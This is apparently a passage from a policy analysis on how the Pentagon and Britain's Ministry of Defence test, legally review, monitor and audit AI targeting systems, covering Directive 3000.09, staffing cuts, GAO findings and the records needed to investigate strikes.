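The directive sets extra requirements for systems with "AI capabilities", but it doesn't define AI or distinguish learned components from written rules. Elsewhere, the Pentagon describes AI as machines performing tasks that normally require human intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence*, a 14 October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, gives the Pentagon's examples, which include recognising patterns, learning from experience and drawing conclusions. A recognition network clearly fits this description. A fuzzy threat evaluator probably does too, because it draws conclusions, even if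 it never learns.

One of the extra requirements fits networks much better than rules. Testers must confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the system's algorithms "on new input data". A network would need retraining and new trials, while engineers could update the Army War College controller by changing one of its nine rules, then use a short script to recheck every combination of inputs. A sensible update to the directive would require different evidence for each kind of change.

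### Software that only recommends targets

The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon expressly includes systems that identify possible targets, point them out to operators or prioritise targets already selected, provided an operator still decides which targets to engage. The Army War College design meets this condition at all three levels of review, because an officer always gives the final authorisation. A weapon system built around it would therefore need testing but not senior approval.

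The directive applies only to weapon systems, so it may not cover a separate program that sends recommendations to a headquarters. This seems to exclude much of what Maven does, although the Pentagon has not published a ruling on it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would direct the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change".

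CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and argues that the Pentagon should treat the software kill chain as a weapon system. Recognition, ranking and pairing would then fall under the same testing rules as the missile at the end of the chain. So could much ordinary planning software, unless the new definition was narrow. It might work to limit the definition to software whose output can put a particular person, vehicle or building on a strike list. The directive would then cover a threat evaluator but not a map viewer.

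Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends tighter definitions rather than a complete rewrite, since people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". Tighter wording would help, but another weakness is that the current distinction depends on whether an operator selects the target, not on how well the operator can check it. An officer with 300 recommendations to approve in a ten-hour shift has two minutes for each, while an officer with 30 has 20 minutes. The system is semi-autonomous in both cases, even though the officer's check is much weaker in the first.

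### Who tests the system

Developers can see the most, including the versions that failed, but they have the strongest reason to want a good result. When the government accepts the system, its own testers can correct for this by using images the developer has never seen. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office has built open-source tools for such tests under the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) programme. The tools can check for duplicate images, simulate blur and other image changes, run adversarial attacks and draw heat maps.

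The tools are designed for image recognition and offer nothing comparable for a fuzzy rule base, but a programmer can write most of the automatic checks on a small rule base in a day. It is harder to find several officers with time to read the rules.

Operational testing comes later, when ordinary troops use the system in realistic conditions. In 1983 Congress created a Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, to oversee these tests independently of the programmes. The director approves test plans for major programmes and reports to both Congress and the defense secretary. Under Directive 3000.09, the office also sets standards for collecting data after a weapon enters service.

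In December 2024, the Pentagon issued DoD Manual 5000.101 on operational testing of "AI-enabled and autonomous systems". A weapon that acts on its own by following written rules should be covered as an autonomous system, even if its developers don't call it AI. A rule-based evaluator that only advises an officer would need to count as AI-enabled to be covered.

Five months later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the test office to shrink from 94 staff to 46: 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He said this would remove redundant work and save more than $300 million a year. The office kept the duties Congress had given it by law, so about half as many people had to oversee much the same major programmes. The staffing figures come from Hegseth's 2025 order and may not match the office's size in late 2026.

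Later that year, GAO found gaps in the Pentagon's policies for testing weapons and made 13 recommendations, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025). GAO wanted to get weapons to troops faster and test them better. These goals can be compatible, since finding a faulty shortcut in an early test costs far less than a recall.

Responsibility for testing may soon move again. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth signed a memo creating Project Agincourt, a plan for a new autonomous warfare command. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* lists a single task force as the body to watch for operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate bill would give a similar command its own authority over operational tests. Testers who work beside the units that will use a weapon can find practical faults quickly.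 But if their commander is also responsible for fielding the weapon on time, they may find it harder to report that it isn't ready. Congress tried to avoid this conflict in 1983.

### Legal review before use

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state to review whether international law would prohibit the use of any new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. Each state decides how to conduct its reviews, and the treaty doesn't require it to publish them. The United States has not ratified the treaty but requires similar reviews under its own directives. Directive 3000.09 requires them for the purchase or modification of any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon system.

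Lawyers have to decide, among other things, whether troops can direct the weapon at a specific military target. If the weapon relies on a recognition network, the answer depends on where troops use it. Shaya's networks did far better in familiar scenes than in new ones, so a lawyer who saw only results from familiar scenes would have no basis for approving the weapon's use in a new setting, such as a town. If the weapon uses fuzzy rules, a lawyer can read the conditions that lead to a high threat score, but still needs test results to know whether the inputs are reliable.

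It is unclear whether retraining a network counts as a modification, because its code and purpose stay the same but its answers may change. Units might put off useful corrections if every retraining required a full legal review, but without any reviews the network in use could become very different from the one approved. The directive has a similar problem with senior approvals. Officials must repeat them when algorithms, targets or operating environments "substantially differ" from those they approved, but the directive gives no measure of how large the difference must be. A force could set a threshold in advance, such as a fall of more than two points in accuracy on any important class of target.

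Lawyers also have less time for some of these reviews. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes an order of 28 September 2026 on counter-drone weapons, under which legal reviews should take no more than 10 days once the lawyers have the information they need. Approvers must use existing test results when another part of the government has already cleared the same component or use, and commanders must weigh the risk of delay along with the risk of using the weapon.

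Delay endangers troops under drone attack, and repeating an identical test does not make them safer. But two bases can face the same drone against very different backgrounds. If the weapon contains a recognition network, test results from a desert base may be a poor guide to how it will perform beside a harbour. The order also exempts systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, from extensive legal review, even though a sensor whose network labels a small aircraft as hostile could strongly influence the decision to shoot.

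### Monitoring after approval

Directive 3000.09 requires each service to watch for changes that call for more tests. GAO surveyed officials on 10 projects, some of which identify targets automatically, to learn how well the Pentagon follows its wider guidelines on responsible AI. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six of the 10 said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the guidelines, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after it entered service.

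Some projects were at an early stage, so a few of these answers may improve. The sample is also small compared with the 378 uses of AI the Pentagon had reported by February 2026. GAO's figures record what officials said, not how often any system made a mistake. Even so, it is worrying that three project officials didn't know about the monitoring. A developer has to plan for monitoring early, because if a system doesn't store its confidence scores, reviewers can't later use them to show that they have become unreliable.

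Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its 10 posts by February 2026, or one person for every 126 reported uses of AI. The division advises projects but doesn't test each system itself. A council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's responsible AI plan were incomplete.

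Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts during a reorganisation that made the Chief Digital and AI Office report to the under secretary for research and engineering. That under secretary also helps to approve autonomous weapons before development. The move could improve coordination, but it puts advice on responsible AI under an official whose main job is to develop new technology.

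### British and NATO rules

Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. It applies to AI throughout the armed forces and the ministry, and therefore covers programs that only recommend targets, which is its main advantage over Directive 3000.09. Senior officers for responsible AI oversee AI work in each major part of the ministry. Project teams must assess ethical risks throughout a system's life and refer the most serious ones to higher officials.

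The ministry's 2022 AI strategy describes AI as technology that lets machines do tasks normally requiring human or biological intelligence, "especially" when they learn from data. Systems that follow written rules can therefore count as AI, but the main concern is systems that learn. Britain is a party to Additional Protocol I, so its new weapons also need an Article 36 review, which lawyers at the ministry's doctrine centre carry out. The ministry does not routinely publish these reviews or its assessments of individual AI systems, so outsiders can compare its rules with the American ones but cannot compare how well the two countries follow them.

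NATO adopted six principles for military AI in 2021, including explainability, reliability and reduction of bias. In February 2023, its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began work on a certification standard to help governments and companies check new projects against the principles. No targeting system appears to have received a public NATO certificate. The principles don't include separate tests for neural networks and fuzzy rules, and member states still review their own weapons.

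### The dispute over speed in 2026

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 made speed a priority. According to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), the strategy lets a Barrier Removal Board waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements that Congress has not written into law, and it requires the department to adopt the most advanced commercial models within 30 days of their release. Directive 3000.09 is itself departmental policy, so the department can remove many of its safeguards if it chooses.

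Kane and Chaudhry accept that many of the old barriers deserved to go, but they complain that the Pentagon has not increased its capacity for testing and legal review to match. In May, it raised the number of companies authorised to supply advanced models for its most secret networks from one to eight, without a similar increase in evaluators or lawyers. The 30-day rule is aimed at general models, such as those that analyse documents in Maven, rather than at recognition networks, but a shortage of people who can test AI would affect both.

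They also argue that the June memorandum made reliable AI a goal without naming an office to lead the work or funding it. This is mostly fair, though the White House did order defence and intelligence leaders to submit standard testing methods within 120 days, by 3 October. Those leaders may classify some of the methods, and the memorandum calls for publication only "where appropriate". The memorandum leaves responsibility with commanders and agency heads, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* contrasts with accountability to external regulators.

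After the strike on the school in Minab, some Democrats in Congress pressed the Pentagon to say whether AI was partly at fault. The Pentagon says it follows the law. Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that Hegseth told a Senate committee, "AI is not making lethal decisions." A Pentagon official added that under the 2023 directive a human operator has always been "in the loop".

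The directive has no such requirement. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and sets out how officials can approve weapons that select and engage targets without further human action. The official may have been describing current practice, and he could well be right about that. But Hegseth's answer also leaves the critics' main question open, because an officer can make every final decision and still approve a wrong target if the software presented it convincingly and there was no time to check. Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

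The Pentagon's plans suggest that the human role may shrink. In April, it revised its joint targeting doctrine without announcing the change or publishing the text. Bloomberg reporters read the text, and their article, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, describes a new chapter that foresees systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This can be true even if the chapter is accurate, because the chapter concerns future systems.

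Congress could settle part of the dispute by law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee has drafted detailed rules on autonomous weapons and military AI, but their final passage is uncertain. The House version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. A future secretary would find a law harder to waive than a directive, which is a good reason to put at least the duty to test and keep records into law.

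### Obstacles to an outside audit

Classification limits who can examine a system, but it doesn't have to prevent an independent audit. Congress and the Pentagon's inspector general employ investigators with security clearances, who could publish the number of trials, the conditions and the error rate for broad groups of targets without revealing which missile the network recognises best. Figures that would still help an enemy, such as those showing a sharp fall in accuracy under a particular kind of netting, belong in a classified annex.

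Contracts can be a harder obstacle. If a company owns the model and its training data, the government may be able to run the network but not search the training images for duplicates or retrain the network with the background removed from the images. GAO has examined 13 AI purchases at four federal agencies, including the Pentagon, and recommended that all four require officials to collect lessons from such purchases systematically. Auditors' access would be a good topic to start with, because an agency has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract. A fuzzy rule base could also be a trade secret, but an auditor can read all of it once the government has obtained it.

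Frequent updates can make an audit out of date before it is finished. By the formula given earlier, 3,000 independent trials without an error support an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the error rate of one version of a network. If the developer retrains the network every month, repeating that test takes 36,000 trials a year. The White House memorandum helps a little, because it requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially change an AI system on which troops depend without the government's knowledge and approval. Auditors should therefore learn when a new version arrives, though this requirement doesn't entitle them to see how the company made it.

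Investigators may also be unable to establish whether a strike involved AI. In *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, Hehir (2026) writes that the Pentagon was asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024 and said it could not determine whether AI had been used. Hehir supports binding limits on autonomous weapons and doesn't quote the reply in full. If her account is right, nobody can count the software's errors in combat, because nobody knows which strikes used it.

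The gap also affects legal investigations. Gary Corn, a former military lawyer, told CNN that investigators looking into Minab would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI system involved. To answer that, they need to know what the commander saw and what the staff knew about the system's reliability. If the commander acted reasonably on a misleading recommendation, investigators should turn to whoever approved the software.

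A useful record would be fairly small. To redo a fuzzy controller's calculation by hand, investigators need the inputs, the commander's risk setting and the version of the rules. For a neural network, they need the original image and a copy of the exact version that labelled it. Kane and Chaudhry cite a rate of 5,000 targets a day for Maven. At that rate, a day's images would take up about 82 megabytes if they were the size of those in MSTAR, and would still fit on one ordinary disk if they were a thousand times larger. The record should also show when the officer received the recommendation, which images they opened and when they approved the strike.
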